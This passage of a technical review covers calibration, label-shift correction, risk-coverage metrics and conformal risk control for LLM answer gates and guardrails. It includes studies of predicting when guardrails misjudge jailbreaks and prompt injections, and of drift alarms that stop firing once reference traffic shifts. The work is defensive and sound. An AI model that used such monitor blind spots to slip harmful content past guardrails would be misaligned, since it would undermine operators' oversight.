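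At π = 0.25, the selector's calibration error (the average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy) was 0.029 with Qwen and 0.054 with Llama, and it rose as π moved away from that value. But 0.25 is also the training setting, where the correction is zero. The low errors therefore show that the selector was well calibrated on data like its training data, and the rise shows that a wrong π worsens calibration. Neither result tests whether the correction gives calibrated probabilities at a new base rate.

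A closer test mixed versions of the same questions with right and wrong contexts in different proportions, so that label shift held by construction. With π set to the true share of right contexts, the system using Qwen beat the best competitor by 25.7 points when 10% of the contexts were right, 21.3 at 50% and 3.5 at 90%. With Llama, the margins were 10.7 points at 10% and 4.4 at 50%. These margins also reflect the notes and the rest of the system, so they don't isolate the correction's effect.

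The scores for each type of context give a rough estimate of how the choice of π affects the average score. At π = 0.25, the Qwen system scored 64.3 on right contexts and 17.9 on wrong ones. At π = 0.99, it scored about 73 and −63.7. Raising π from 0.25 to 0.99 therefore adds about 8 points to the average if 99% of contexts are right, but subtracts about 36 if only half are. Overestimating π can thus lose many more points than leaving it unchanged.

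### Where it failed

ClashEval is a benchmark of 10,942 questions with documents. Only 11.4% of the documents are unmodified, and the rest contain altered numbers, dates or names. With Llama, the selector gave an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time. Setting π to the true value of 0.114 lowered its calibration error only from 0.35 to 0.31. The system scored −29.1, while GenRead, which ignores the document, scored −9.5. With Llama, GenRead abstained on 62% of the questions.

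Knowing the base rate was not enough because the cases within each class had changed. Pham Van and Tran had trained the selector on short facts, where a wrong context usually names the wrong person or place. ClashEval's documents are passages of prose, and a passage with a slightly altered dosage may look much more like a correct context than any wrong context in the selector's training data. The correction adds the same constant to the log-odds of every context answer, so it can't reorder those answers or undo a change that raises the scores of some wrong answers more than others. On the altered documents, the selector's probabilities did not rank right answers above wrong ones with either language model.

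A software fault makes the Llama result harder to interpret. Llama often wrote its answers as a name followed by a value, and the system kept only the name. On many questions, therefore, none of the candidates contained the right value, which may explain some of the miscalibration. But Qwen rarely used that format, and its scores also failed to rank answers on altered documents. The Qwen system could answer 93% of questions with at most 5% of its answers wrong when all documents were original, but only 16% at the same error limit when a tenth of the documents were altered.

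Pham Van and Tran point out that calibration error on ClashEval was still lowest at the true π, and they take this as a sign that the correction moves scores in the right direction. This is weak evidence, because any downward correction will usually improve scores that are much too high.

The accuracy of the model's memory is a second base rate, and the correction does not adjust for it. Answering from memory, Qwen was right about as often as it was wrong on GRACE, but it was wrong on 60.5% of 1,000 questions about housing law. On the housing-law questions, the system scored 2.0 at π = 0.25 and 8.8 at π = 0.99, while the plain reader scored 11.4. Raising π helped because it made the system rely less on the model's memory, which was less accurate on these questions.

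### Estimating π by counting

Pham Van and Tran leave estimating π from unlabelled data to future work. They suggest setting it by judgment, at 0.25 for unverified contexts, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones and at least 0.9 for curated ones. Under label shift, however, unlabelled scores are enough to estimate it.

The simplest method starts from q, the share of new cases that score above the threshold. These are the positives above the threshold plus the negatives above it:

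q = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

TPR and FPR come from the calibration set, and under label shift they still apply. Solving for π gives

π = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

If a gate has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, accepting 32% of new answers implies a base rate of (0.32 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or 20%.

With more than two classes, the method needs one such equation for each class the classifier can predict. The rates come from the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it assigns cases of each true class to each predicted class. Saerens and colleagues described solving these equations together as the standard way to estimate new base rates, and the idea goes back at least to epidemiology in 1966. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), Lipton, Wang and Smola applied it to modern machine-learning classifiers, proved that the estimates converge to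 the true values, and bounded their error. The classifier can be biased or badly calibrated, because the equations use only its decisions and their measured error rates.

The denominator of the formula is Youden's J, so a small J magnifies every measurement error. An error in q shifts the estimate of π by 1/J times the error, and an error in FPR shifts it by (1 − π)/J times the error. The table assumes a true base rate of 20%, 1,000 unlabelled cases, and a calibration set with 500 cases of each class.

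| TPR | FPR | J | Standard error of the estimated π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.05 | 0.49 |

In the last row, the standard error is almost half the possible range of π. When J is zero, q equals FPR at every base rate, so it contains no information about π. The error bound of Lipton and colleagues grows without limit as J approaches zero.

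### Estimating π by expectation-maximisation

Counting treats a score just above the threshold the same as one far above it. The method that Saerens and colleagues proposed uses the scores themselves. It applies expectation-maximisation, a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data, here the labels, are missing:

1. Start with π equal to the calibration base rate.
2. Correct every new score to the current π with the log-odds formula.
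3. Set π to the average of the corrected scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until π stops changing.

Suppose a predictor gives only two scores, 0.8 and 0.2, both calibrated at a base rate of 50%. In the new data, 32% of answers score 0.8 and 68% score 0.2. The average score is 0.39, which becomes the new π. Correcting the original scores to a base rate of 0.39 turns them into 0.72 and 0.14, which average 0.32 across the new data. The next three rounds give 0.28, 0.26 and 0.24. The estimate settles at 0.20, where the corrected scores are 0.50 and 0.06 and again average 0.20.

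Counting gave the same answer from the same data because a predictor with only two scores carries no more information than its threshold decisions. Garg and colleagues proved a general version of this connection. They found that expectation-maximisation does about as well as counting when given only the information in the confusion matrix, and better when given finer-grained calibrated scores. In their experiments, its mean squared error was 2 to 10 times lower than that of counting.

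The extra information helps only if the scores are calibrated. If the same predictor reported 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, the procedure would settle at 0.275. Counting would still give 0.20, because the same answers would be above the threshold. Garg and colleagues derive the error for a two-score case like this one and find that it grows with the size of the shift and with the miscalibration.

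Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data, using networks trained at a base rate of 50%. When the true base rate was 10%, expectation-maximisation estimated 14.7% and counting estimated 18.1%. The comparison may have put counting at a disadvantage, because they measured TPR and FPR on the networks' training data, where a network usually performs better than on new data. That would inflate J and pull the counting estimate towards q.

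### Calibrating first, and what came later

By 2018 most classifiers of interest were large neural networks, whose probabilities are often badly calibrated, and Lipton and colleagues presented counting as a method that could tolerate this. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020) calibrated the scores on held-out data and then applied the older method, expectation-maximisation. This beat Lipton and colleagues' method and a refinement of it on handwritten digits, small photographs and scans for diabetic eye disease.

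The type of calibration mattered because temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's raw outputs by one constant, often left some classes with average probabilities that were too high or too low. Adding a separate constant for each class fixed this. With two classes, the result is ordinary Platt scaling. Alexandari and colleagues also set the old base rate, where the procedure starts, to the average calibrated score on held-out data instead of the share of positive labels. If the base rate hasn't changed, the procedure then returns the value it started from, even when the scores are somewhat biased. They also proved that the function the procedure maximizes is concave, so it can't stop at a solution that is only locally best, as Saerens and colleagues had warned it might.

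Since 2020, a newer method has outperformed expectation-maximisation in at least some tests. In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) first count the predicted classes among the most confident cases. They then work through the remaining cases in order of confidence, correcting each score to match the running count before adding its predicted class to that count. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the new method's mean squared error under a moderate shift was 0.57 thousandths, against 1.23 for expectation-maximisation and 1.47 for a confusion-matrix method. All three used scores calibrated with the per-class constants on 2,500 images. Without calibration, and under the strongest shift, the confusion-matrix method was best at 5.27, against 12.62 for the new method and 14.06 for expectation-maximisation. Calibration therefore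 still matters, but expectation-maximisation is no longer the best way to use calibrated scores on this benchmark.

The new method may not suit gates because it assumes an accurate classifier that is confident about most cases, and correctness predictors are often neither accurate nor confident. In the previous section's bell-curve example, the most accurate threshold marked only 1.4% of windows as ready when 13% were, so counting predicted classes would badly underestimate π.

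Zhang and colleagues also question whether correcting the scores is always worthwhile. Under the strongest shift they tested, correction raised accuracy slightly but substantially lowered the share of each class that the classifier identified, averaged across classes (balanced accuracy, when there are two classes). As with the readiness probe, the most accurate rule at a low base rate misses many of the rare cases. The remedy is to keep the corrected probabilities and choose a threshold based on how harmful each kind of error is.

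### Testing whether label shift holds

Two of the papers offer statistical tests for whether the base rate π has changed. Saerens and colleagues compare how well the new data fit the old base rate and the estimated one. Lipton and colleagues compare the classifier's outputs on old and new data. Both tests rely on the assumption that only π has changed, so they can't verify label shift, although they are easy to mistake for tests of it. If harder questions or longer documents had altered the scores within each class, either test could indicate a change in π that never took place.

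An impossible base-rate estimate is one warning sign. Under label shift, q must lie between FPR and TPR, apart from sampling error, because π must lie between 0 and 1. The readiness probe in the previous section marked 99.3% of OVO-Bench windows as ready at its old threshold. If its TPR on the original data was below 99.3%, the formula would put the base rate above 100%.

Comparing several thresholds is a stronger check. Garg and colleagues show that under label shift, a single set of class proportions must reproduce the whole distribution of scores in the new data. Every threshold should therefore give the same π, within sampling error. Suppose a gate has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 at a strict threshold, and 0.95 and 0.5 at a looser one. If 32% of new cases pass the strict threshold, π is 20%, and 59% should pass the looser one. If 70% pass the looser one instead, π would be 44%, and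 label shift can't explain both results. This check needs no new labels, but a consistent result doesn't prove label shift, since other changes can produce the same distribution of scores.

The formula can give a plausible but misleading estimate, as it does for the first section's mixture of easy and hard questions. When the share of easy questions rose from 50% to 90%, the true base rate rose from 55% to 83%, and the gate accepted 78.3% of answers. With the calibration set's TPR and FPR, the formula gives a base rate of 94%, which implies that 1.1% of accepted answers are wrong. The actual share is 5.6%, and the true base rate gives a closer prediction of 3.2%.

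A developer with labelled cases from the new setting can test the label-shift assumption directly by measuring TPR and FPR again. In this example the FPR doubles from 0.13 to 0.26, which 100 labelled wrong answers would usually be enough to detect. But only 17% of the new answers are wrong, so finding 100 of them means checking about 600 answers. With that many labels, the developer can measure π directly and refit the threshold without assuming label shift.

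## Predicting a guardrail's mistakes: the "always correct" baseline and the area under the risk-coverage curve

Remeasuring a gate's TPR and FPR requires labelled cases from the new setting, which privacy rules sometimes forbid anyone to read. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) examined this problem for guardrails, which are classifiers that mark text as an attack or as benign. They trained correctness predictors on public labelled data and tested how well these predictors detected a guardrail's mistakes on datasets not used in training. Here the positive class is "the guardrail's verdict is right", so the base rate π is the guardrail's accuracy.

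### Thirteen datasets, each held out in turn

The thirteen datasets contain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, ordinary chatbot prompts and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a document or email to hijack the model that reads it. Faulkner and colleagues trained each predictor on twelve datasets and tested it on the thirteenth, repeating this for every dataset. The predictor received only the text and the guardrail's verdict, not the guardrail's confidence or activations, which are often unavailable for commercial guardrails.

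The baseline is "always correct", a constant rule that predicts every guardrail verdict is right, so its accuracy equals the guardrail's. A predictor's lift is its accuracy minus the guardrail's, which measures the benefit over having no predictor. The table gives lifts in percentage points, averaged over the thirteen datasets with equal weight.

| | Granite Guardian 2B | Qwen3Guard 8B | GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B |
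|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of "always correct" | 58% | 68% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4, best of three prompts | +25.8 | +11.2 | +13.6 |
| Phi-4 14B, fine-tuned | +14.8 | +8.2 | +6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | +13.2 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, fine-tuned | +6.0 | −2.3 | −0.9 |
| Small network on text embeddings | +14.4 | +3.0 | +1.2 |
| Small network on private fingerprints | +0.9 | −0.5 | +3.1 |

GPT-5.4's prompt contained ten example verdicts. In the basic version, about half of these were wrong, and the prompt included a warning that this was not the true error rate. Embeddings are numerical summaries of the text, and the fingerprints are coarser, noisier versions of them, meant to stop anyone from recovering the text.

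The averages conceal large differences between datasets. GPT-5.4's 11.2 points on Qwen3Guard came from improvements on only six of the thirteen.

A guardrail's verdict has only two possible values, so judging whether it is right amounts to classifying the text again. GPT-5.4 was in effect a second guardrail, and its best accuracy was similar for all three guardrails it checked (84%, 79% and 83%). Most of the difference in its lift between guardrails therefore comes from their own accuracy.

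### Why lift shrinks while ranking survives

Suppose a predictor flags 60% of wrong verdicts and 15% of right ones as mistakes. As with the readiness probe, the gain over the constant rule depends on the base rate:

lift = (1 − π) × 0.60 − π × 0.15.

The lift is 16.5 points for a guardrail that is right 58% of the time, 8 points for one that is right 69% of the time, and −7.5 points at 90%. The predictor ranks verdicts equally well in all three cases. The lift falls because a more accurate guardrail leaves the predictor fewer mistakes to catch and more correct verdicts to flag by accident.

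The AUROCs in *CorrectGuard* only partly fit this account. Phi-4's AUROC was 0.77, 0.73 and 0.78 on the three guardrails, although its lift on the last was less than half its lift on the first. But Llama's AUROC dropped from 0.69 on Granite Guardian to 0.55 on Qwen3Guard, which is close to chance, so Faulkner and colleagues overstate the results when they describe AUROC as high for every predictor.

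Outside security, too, a predictor has little room to beat the "always correct" baseline when the model it judges is usually right. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, predicted whether Gemma3-27B had answered questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Gemma was right 78.8% of the time. The predictors' accuracies ranged from 78.9% to 83.6%, so the weakest barely beat "always correct". Their AUROCs differed much more, from 0.71 to 0.87. When they moved their best predictor from MMLU to trivia questions, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on trivia (both had an AUROC of about 0.90), but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the trivia-trained predictor. Recalibrating it with 5% of the trivia data cut the error to 0.031.

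Faulkner and colleagues had no such labels to recalibrate with. Their lowest calibration error was 0.206, from Phi-4 judging GPT-OSS-Safeguard. "Always correct" assigns every verdict a probability of 1, so its calibration error equals the guardrail's error rate, here 0.307. A constant equal to each dataset's base rate would be a stricter baseline because it is perfectly calibrated, but an operator couldn't compute it without labels. Even so, an error of 0.206 is far too large for the scores to serve as estimates of accuracy, and Faulkner and colleagues recommend using them only to rank verdicts.

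AUROC compares right verdicts with wrong ones, so it is undefined on a dataset where the guardrail gets everything right or everything wrong. It is still defined on a dataset made up entirely of attacks, as long as the guardrail catches some and misses others. Faulkner and colleagues left datasets where AUROC is undefined out of the AUROC average but kept them in the averages for accuracy and calibration. On a dataset where the guardrail makes no mistakes, "always correct" scores 100%, and a predictor can only match it or do worse. The average AUROC therefore leaves out any false flags the predictor raises on those datasets.

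### What the area under the risk-coverage curve measures

To use the ranking, an operator could accept the verdicts with the highest scores and send the rest to a stronger system. At a threshold where 10% of accepted verdicts were wrong, the best predictors accepted between 24% and 36% of all verdicts, depending on the guardrail. Allowing 15% to be wrong raised coverage to between 38% and 52%. The fingerprint network accepted 14% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts at the 10% limit and under 2% for the other two guardrails. Faulkner and colleagues set these thresholds using the test labels. An operator who can't read the traffic has no such labels, and a threshold chosen in advance may not achieve the same coverage at the same error rate.

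The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, against coverage. The area under it, AURC, averages that error rate over all coverages. For N verdicts sorted from highest score to lowest, AURC is the mean of the error rates among the top 1, the top 2 and so on up to all N. A lower AURC is better. *CorrectGuard* reports best values between 0.170 and 0.217, compared with 0.330 to 0.438 for accepting verdicts in no particular order.

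Those unranked values are just error rates. As *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) notes in a study of chemical identification, rejecting cases in arbitrary order leaves the expected risk the same at every coverage, so a random ranking's AURC equals the overall error rate. A perfect ranking accepts no errors until the right answers run out. Integrating the curve from that point gives it an AURC of

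e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e),

where e is the error rate. With e = 0.30, this is 0.050. A random ranking of answers that are 95% correct also has an AURC of 0.050. The same value can thus come from flawless ranking of a mediocre model or from no ranking at all of a good one. For the error rates in *CorrectGuard*, perfect ranking would give roughly 0.06 to 0.11, so the reported values are well short of perfect but clearly better than random.

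Excess AURC still depends on the error rate, even though it subtracts the perfect ranking's AURC to remove that effect. For a random ranking, excess AURC is −(1 − e) × ln(1 − e), where e is the error rate. This is 0.049 when 95% of answers are correct and 0.250 when 70% are.

### Traub and colleagues' alternative

Traub and colleagues objected in 2024 that AURC gives far too much weight to errors near the top of the ranking. An error at rank r adds 1/r to the selective risk at that rank, 1/(r + 1) at the next, and so on down to 1/N at the last. In a list of 1,000 answers, an error ranked first therefore adds about 11 times as much to AURC as one ranked 500th. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in a different form. The weight on an error is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with no higher confidence, and it grows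 without limit as G approaches 1, even though the order of the most confident cases often means little.

Traub and colleagues showed the effect on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared two systems, and the one with higher accuracy and better ranking had the worse AURC. Four confident errors, out of its 446 errors, caused the peaks in its selective risk up to a coverage of about 27%. The confidently misclassified photographs were ambiguous or mislabeled, so faults in the test data can determine which system appears better.

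Their replacement averages the joint risk, the share of all cases that are both accepted and wrong. This is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC, and for right-or-wrong answers it has a simple formula. Averaging over all coverages is the same as picking an answer at random and putting the threshold at its score. AUGRC is then the probability that another random answer is wrong and scores above that threshold. This can happen in two ways:

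- Both answers are wrong, with probability (1 − acc)², where acc is the model's accuracy. The answer being tested outranks the one that set the threshold half the time, which contributes (1 − acc)²/2.
- The answer being tested is wrong and the threshold answer is right, with probability acc × (1 − acc). The wrong answer outranks the right one with probability 1 − AUROC.

Adding the two gives

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + (1 − acc)²/2.

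AUGRC is also half the chance that, of two random answers, both are wrong or a wrong one ranks above a right one. Traub and colleagues describe it as the full chance, but the factor of two is needed because either answer may be the wrong one that ranks higher.

AUGRC still combines ranking with accuracy, by design, since a more accurate model has fewer errors to let through. A random ranking has an AUGRC of half the error rate. But unlike AURC, AUGRC always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed. Two systems with 20 answers each illustrate the difference.

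| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 16 | 15 |
| Ranks of the wrong answers | 1, 18, 19, 20 | 8, 10, 14, 18, 20 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.750 | 0.733 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.195 | 0.120 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.060 | 0.081 |

For System A, the formula gives 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2²/2 = 0.060. System A is more accurate and ranks its answers better, yet its AURC is much worse. The single error at the top of its list accounts for 0.180 of the 0.195.

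Which system is better depends on the coverage the user needs, so AURC isn't necessarily wrong about them. If a user accepts only the five most confident answers from each system, one of System A's is wrong and none of System B's. With 14 accepted, 7% of System A's are wrong and 21% of System B's. Both areas average over coverages that the user may never choose. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting AUGRC to the relevant range when some coverages are known not to matter.

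In a 2024 benchmark of 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three scores on five of the datasets. This showed that the choice of metric affects published rankings, but not which ranking would serve users better. AURC remains common, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a popular summary.

Later work has found problems with AUGRC, some of which it shares with other metrics. Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, points out that two classifiers with identical predictions have the same accuracy whatever the true labels are, but can have different AUGRCs if they rank those predictions differently. Finding the classifier with the better AUGRC therefore requires labels even for examples on which the classifiers agree. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, the smallest set of labels that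 would have determined the winner averaged 56% to 57% of the test data. Choosing exactly among confidence scores for pretrained image classifiers took 68% to 91% of 10,000 labels. Computing the area with rectangles instead of trapezoids can also reverse a close comparison, because it adds a small amount to AUGRC for each error.

AURC can also mislead because some errors are worse than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same AURC but different usefulness, because one makes its serious mistakes with more confidence. AURC can even rank the less useful system as better. The proof extends to any metric computed only from the order of right and wrong answers, which includes AUGRC in the form above. For a guardrail, a missed attack and a blocked harmless request are both errors, but they are rarely equally bad. AUGRC can weight errors by severity, but then the formula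 in terms of accuracy and AUROC no longer applies.

### How pooling datasets changes a ranking score

Faulkner and colleagues computed AUROC within each dataset and averaged the results, but they pooled the verdicts from all the datasets to compute AURC. The two procedures can give very different impressions when the datasets have different base rates.

Suppose a predictor has an AUROC of 0.70 within each of two equally sized datasets, and every score in the first dataset is higher than every score in the second.

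| Guardrail's accuracy, high-scoring dataset | Guardrail's accuracy, low-scoring dataset | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.26 |

In the first row, 32% of the pairs of a right and a wrong verdict have both verdicts from the same dataset, and the predictor orders 70% of those correctly. Another 64% pair a right verdict from the first dataset with a wrong one from the second, and the predictor orders all of them correctly. It orders the remaining 4% backwards. The total is 0.32 × 0.70 + 0.64, or 0.86. Reversing the base rates swaps the 64% and the 4%, which lowers the total to 0.26, even though the ranking within each dataset is unchanged.

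The same thing happens to AURC. A predictor that gives every verdict in a dataset the same score can't rank the verdicts within it, but the pooled AURC still depends on which dataset it scores higher. With base rates of 80% and 20%, the pooled AURC is 0.29 if the dataset with the higher base rate gets the higher score and 0.71 if it gets the lower one, compared with 0.50 for a random order.

*Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) reports this inflation in a cancer detector tested on American exams, 0.9% of which showed cancer, and British exams, 31.4% of which did. The AUROC was 0.838 on the American exams and 0.892 on the British ones, but 0.945 on the two combined. The detector gave British exams higher scores whether or not they showed cancer. This helped it rank most pairs correctly in the combined set, where about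 77% of the pairs of a cancer and a healthy exam matched a British cancer with an American healthy exam. Training on equal numbers of cancers and of healthy exams from each country raised the American AUROC to 0.861 and the British one to 0.918, but lowered the combined one to 0.920.

Pooling may have affected *CorrectGuard* in a similar way. On Qwen3Guard's verdicts, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 had an average AUROC of 0.65, behind Phi-4 at 0.73 and the embedding network at 0.69. Yet in the pooled list it accepted the most verdicts at the 10% error limit. It may have been better at telling easy datasets from hard ones than at ranking verdicts within each dataset. Dataset size is another possible explanation, because seven of the thirteen datasets have 6,000 texts each and together make up 90% of the pooled list, while the average weights all thirteen equally.

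The scores in the pooled list also came from thirteen separately trained versions of each predictor. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns about pooling such scores in cross-validation. The adjustment to the scores differs from one round to the next, so a pooled AURC can differ appreciably from the average of the AURCs for each round.

Recognising the type of text is a legitimate way to predict a guardrail's mistakes if its real traffic contains the same mixture of types as the test data. An operator who handles both ordinary chat and suspicious emails benefits from knowing that the guardrail is less reliable on emails. That knowledge doesn't help an operator who handles only emails, who needs the AUROC or AURC measured on emails alone.

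### Separate predictors for safe and unsafe verdicts

A guardrail's verdict also divides its traffic into groups with different error rates. Wrong "safe" verdicts miss harmful content, while wrong "unsafe" verdicts block harmless content. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained two probes on the guardrail's internal activations, one for "safe" verdicts and one for "unsafe" verdicts, to estimate the probability that a verdict is right. Their system reverses the verdict if this probability falls below 50%. They counted a verdict as right if it matched the label that a language model gave when applying a written safety policy.

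Across three guardrails and two datasets, "always correct" had an accuracy between 78.7% and 93.2%. Lift fell each time the guardrail's accuracy rose, from 13.3 points at the lowest accuracy to 1.3 at the highest, while the probes' AUROC stayed between 0.936 and 0.961. This is better evidence that lift shrinks as accuracy rises than *CorrectGuard* offers, because two of the three guardrails in that paper were almost equally accurate. The AUROCs are much higher than *CorrectGuard*'s, but these probes had access to activations, and their test cases came from the same dataset as their training cases.

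Sandoval and Topcu prove that one calibration map can't be accurate for both safe and unsafe verdicts if the same score corresponds to a different chance of being right for each. Suppose 80% of the verdicts with a certain score are safe and 95% of those are right, while the other 20% are unsafe and only 55% of those are right. A single map fitted to all of them assigns 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55, or 87%, to both. That is 8 points too low for the safe verdicts and 32 points too high for the rarer unsafe ones.

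In their experiments, however, separate calibration added less than 0.03 points of accuracy once the probes themselves were separate. The gain came from letting each probe use different features, which improved accuracy by 0.8 to 5.3 points over a single probe with the same calibration map. Separate maps did help a single shared probe, and for one guardrail, Beaver, they raised AUROC from 0.914 to 0.935 on one dataset. Such maps normally keep the order of cases within each verdict, so this increase is the pooling effect again. The maps made scores more comparable between the two verdicts without improving the ranking within either.

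The system can also use these estimates to warn of a change in traffic without new labels. It counts how often the estimated probability of being right falls below 50% and below 95%, separately for each type of verdict, and raises an alarm when low estimates remain more frequent than in a reference period. Separate counts help because harmful material that the guardrail misses receives a safe verdict, so it doesn't raise the share of traffic blocked.

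Sandoval and Topcu tested the alarm on Llama-Guard-3 by adding a category of harmful material absent from the probes' training and slowly raising its share of traffic from zero to 30%. They did this ten times for each of ten categories. The alarm sounded in all 100 runs, always among the safe verdicts, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic. In 20 more runs, they added harmless material that the guardrail tended to block, and the alarm sounded every time among the unsafe verdicts.

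A detection rate of 100% means little without the false alarm rate, because a monitor that always raises an alarm also detects every change. One of the comparison methods, which tracks how often the guardrail's confidence is low, raised an alarm on all 90 streams with no added material. The correctness-based monitor raised one on 14 of the 90. A simpler test, which compares the distribution of the guardrail's scores with the reference period, also detected all 100 changes, at a median share of 13.4%, with no false alarms. The correctness-based monitor gave slightly earlier warnings than this test but more false ones, and it isn't clear which would be better if both had the same false alarm rate.

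An alarm also doesn't show how far accuracy has fallen. If the probes are calibrated to current traffic, their average estimate for each verdict equals the share of those verdicts that are right, but a change in traffic can break that calibration. Sandoval and Topcu therefore collect labels after each alarm and refit the probes. This restored the required performance in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, using a median of 600 labels, without retraining the guardrail.

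After each successful repair, the new mixture of traffic became the reference. In two of five longer simulations, a further category of harmful material triggered no alarm. By then, earlier harmful categories made up 43% of the reference traffic in one simulation and 54% in the other, and the new material no longer made low estimates noticeably more common. Without an alarm, the system collected no labels, so nobody could tell whether the guardrail was missing the new material.

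## Statistical guarantees for systems that may abstain

A gate that keeps errors within a limit on its calibration set may exceed that limit in use. This can happen by chance if the calibration set contains unusually few errors. Methods with statistical guarantees allow for chance by setting a slightly stricter threshold than the calibration data alone would suggest. Most of these guarantees also require new cases to resemble the calibration cases, and a change in the base rate can break that condition.

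### How conformal risk control chooses a threshold

Conformal risk control, which dates from 2022, gives each case a loss between 0 and 1 and keeps the expected loss on the next case at or below a limit α. For a gate, the loss can be 1 when it accepts a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, which makes the expected loss the joint risk. With n calibration cases, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

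(total calibration loss + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 treats the next case as an accepted error. With 999 calibration answers and a limit of 5%, the gate may accept at most 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1)/1,000 is 0.05.

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one population satisfy this. Suppose someone knew the losses of all n + 1 cases and chose the lowest threshold that kept their average loss at or below α. The next case is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at that threshold is also at or below α. The real threshold is calculated with the next case's loss set to its maximum, so it is at least as strict, and a stricter threshold can't increase that case's loss. If the base rate has fallen, the next answer is more likely to be wrong than a calibration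 answer, and the argument fails.

Selective risk is harder to control because a stricter threshold can raise it. System A in the previous section ranked a wrong answer first, so accepting only its top answer gave a selective risk of 100%. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes two remedies for losses that can rise like this. One replaces each case's loss with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one, which keeps the guarantee for finite samples but is conservative. The other does the same to the average loss, which is less conservative but guaranteed only in the limit of large samples.

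*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses the same name for a different method. The method starts at the strictest threshold, computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers, and loosens the threshold until the bound first exceeds α. The resulting gate's selective risk is at most α with a chosen probability, such as 90%, over the draw of the calibration set. The 2022 method limits only the average risk over possible calibration sets, so an individual gate may exceed α more often.

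### Two empty passes

The constant rules from the first section can satisfy these limits too. Always abstaining meets any limit on joint risk, and always accepting meets a limit on either risk if the model's error rate is below that limit. If 5% of answers are wrong and the limit is 10%, conformal risk control will normally accept every answer, since it uses the lowest permitted threshold.

Selective risk is undefined when the system always abstains, because it is then zero divided by zero. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) notes that research on selective classification had already established that a limit on risk needs an accompanying coverage guarantee. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) presents a two-stage method that enforces both.

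In the running example, with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2, a limit can fail after calibration if the base rate falls from 80% to 40% under label shift.

| | π = 80% | π = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 68% | 44% |
| Joint risk | 4% | 12% |
| Selective risk | 5.9% | 27.3% |

The gate's joint and selective risks are both within a 10% limit at the old base rate and above it at the new one. The joint risk can't exceed the gate's FPR of 20%, even if every answer is wrong, but the selective risk can reach 100%.

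Kotte calculates how much any system must abstain to keep selective risk within α. If the system answers a share c of questions, accepted errors make up at most αc of all cases, and withheld errors at most 1 − c. The model's overall error rate μ therefore can't exceed αc + (1 − c), which means that

share withheld ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

To keep errors to 10% of accepted answers, a gate must withhold at least 11% of all answers when the base rate is 80%, and at least 56% when it is 40%. Only a gate that ranks answers perfectly can meet the limit while withholding so few. The example gate withholds 56% at the lower base rate, but more than a quarter of its accepted answers are still wrong because some of the answers it withholds are right.

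In an early experiment with unfamiliar questions, Kamath and colleagues (2020) tested a question-answering model that was right about 60% of the time. With a perfect ranking of its answers, the model could have answered 67% of questions with 90% of those answers correct. Ranking answers by the model's own probabilities let it answer only 21% of questions at the same accuracy. Using a correctness predictor trained only on the familiar dataset raised this to 27%, and adding training examples from a third dataset raised it to 29%. Like Faulkner and colleagues, Kamath and colleagues set the confidence thresholds for these results using the test labels.

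Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them unchanged to another where the model's error rate was above the limit. Selective risk exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers. It also exceeded the limit under adaptive conformal inference, which updates the threshold after each labelled answer, at all seven step sizes. But that method targets joint risk, whereas the limit applied to selective risk. As printed, its update rule also lowers the threshold after an accepted error, which would make it accept more answers. If the experiments used that form, they were a poor test of adaptive methods.

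### A certificate with a coverage floor

*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who promises to answer at least a share β of questions, the coverage floor, and to get at most a share α of those answers wrong. The operator has labelled answers from the calibration setting and unlabelled cases from the new setting. The method either certifies, at a stated confidence, that a particular threshold meets both requirements, or refuses to certify one.

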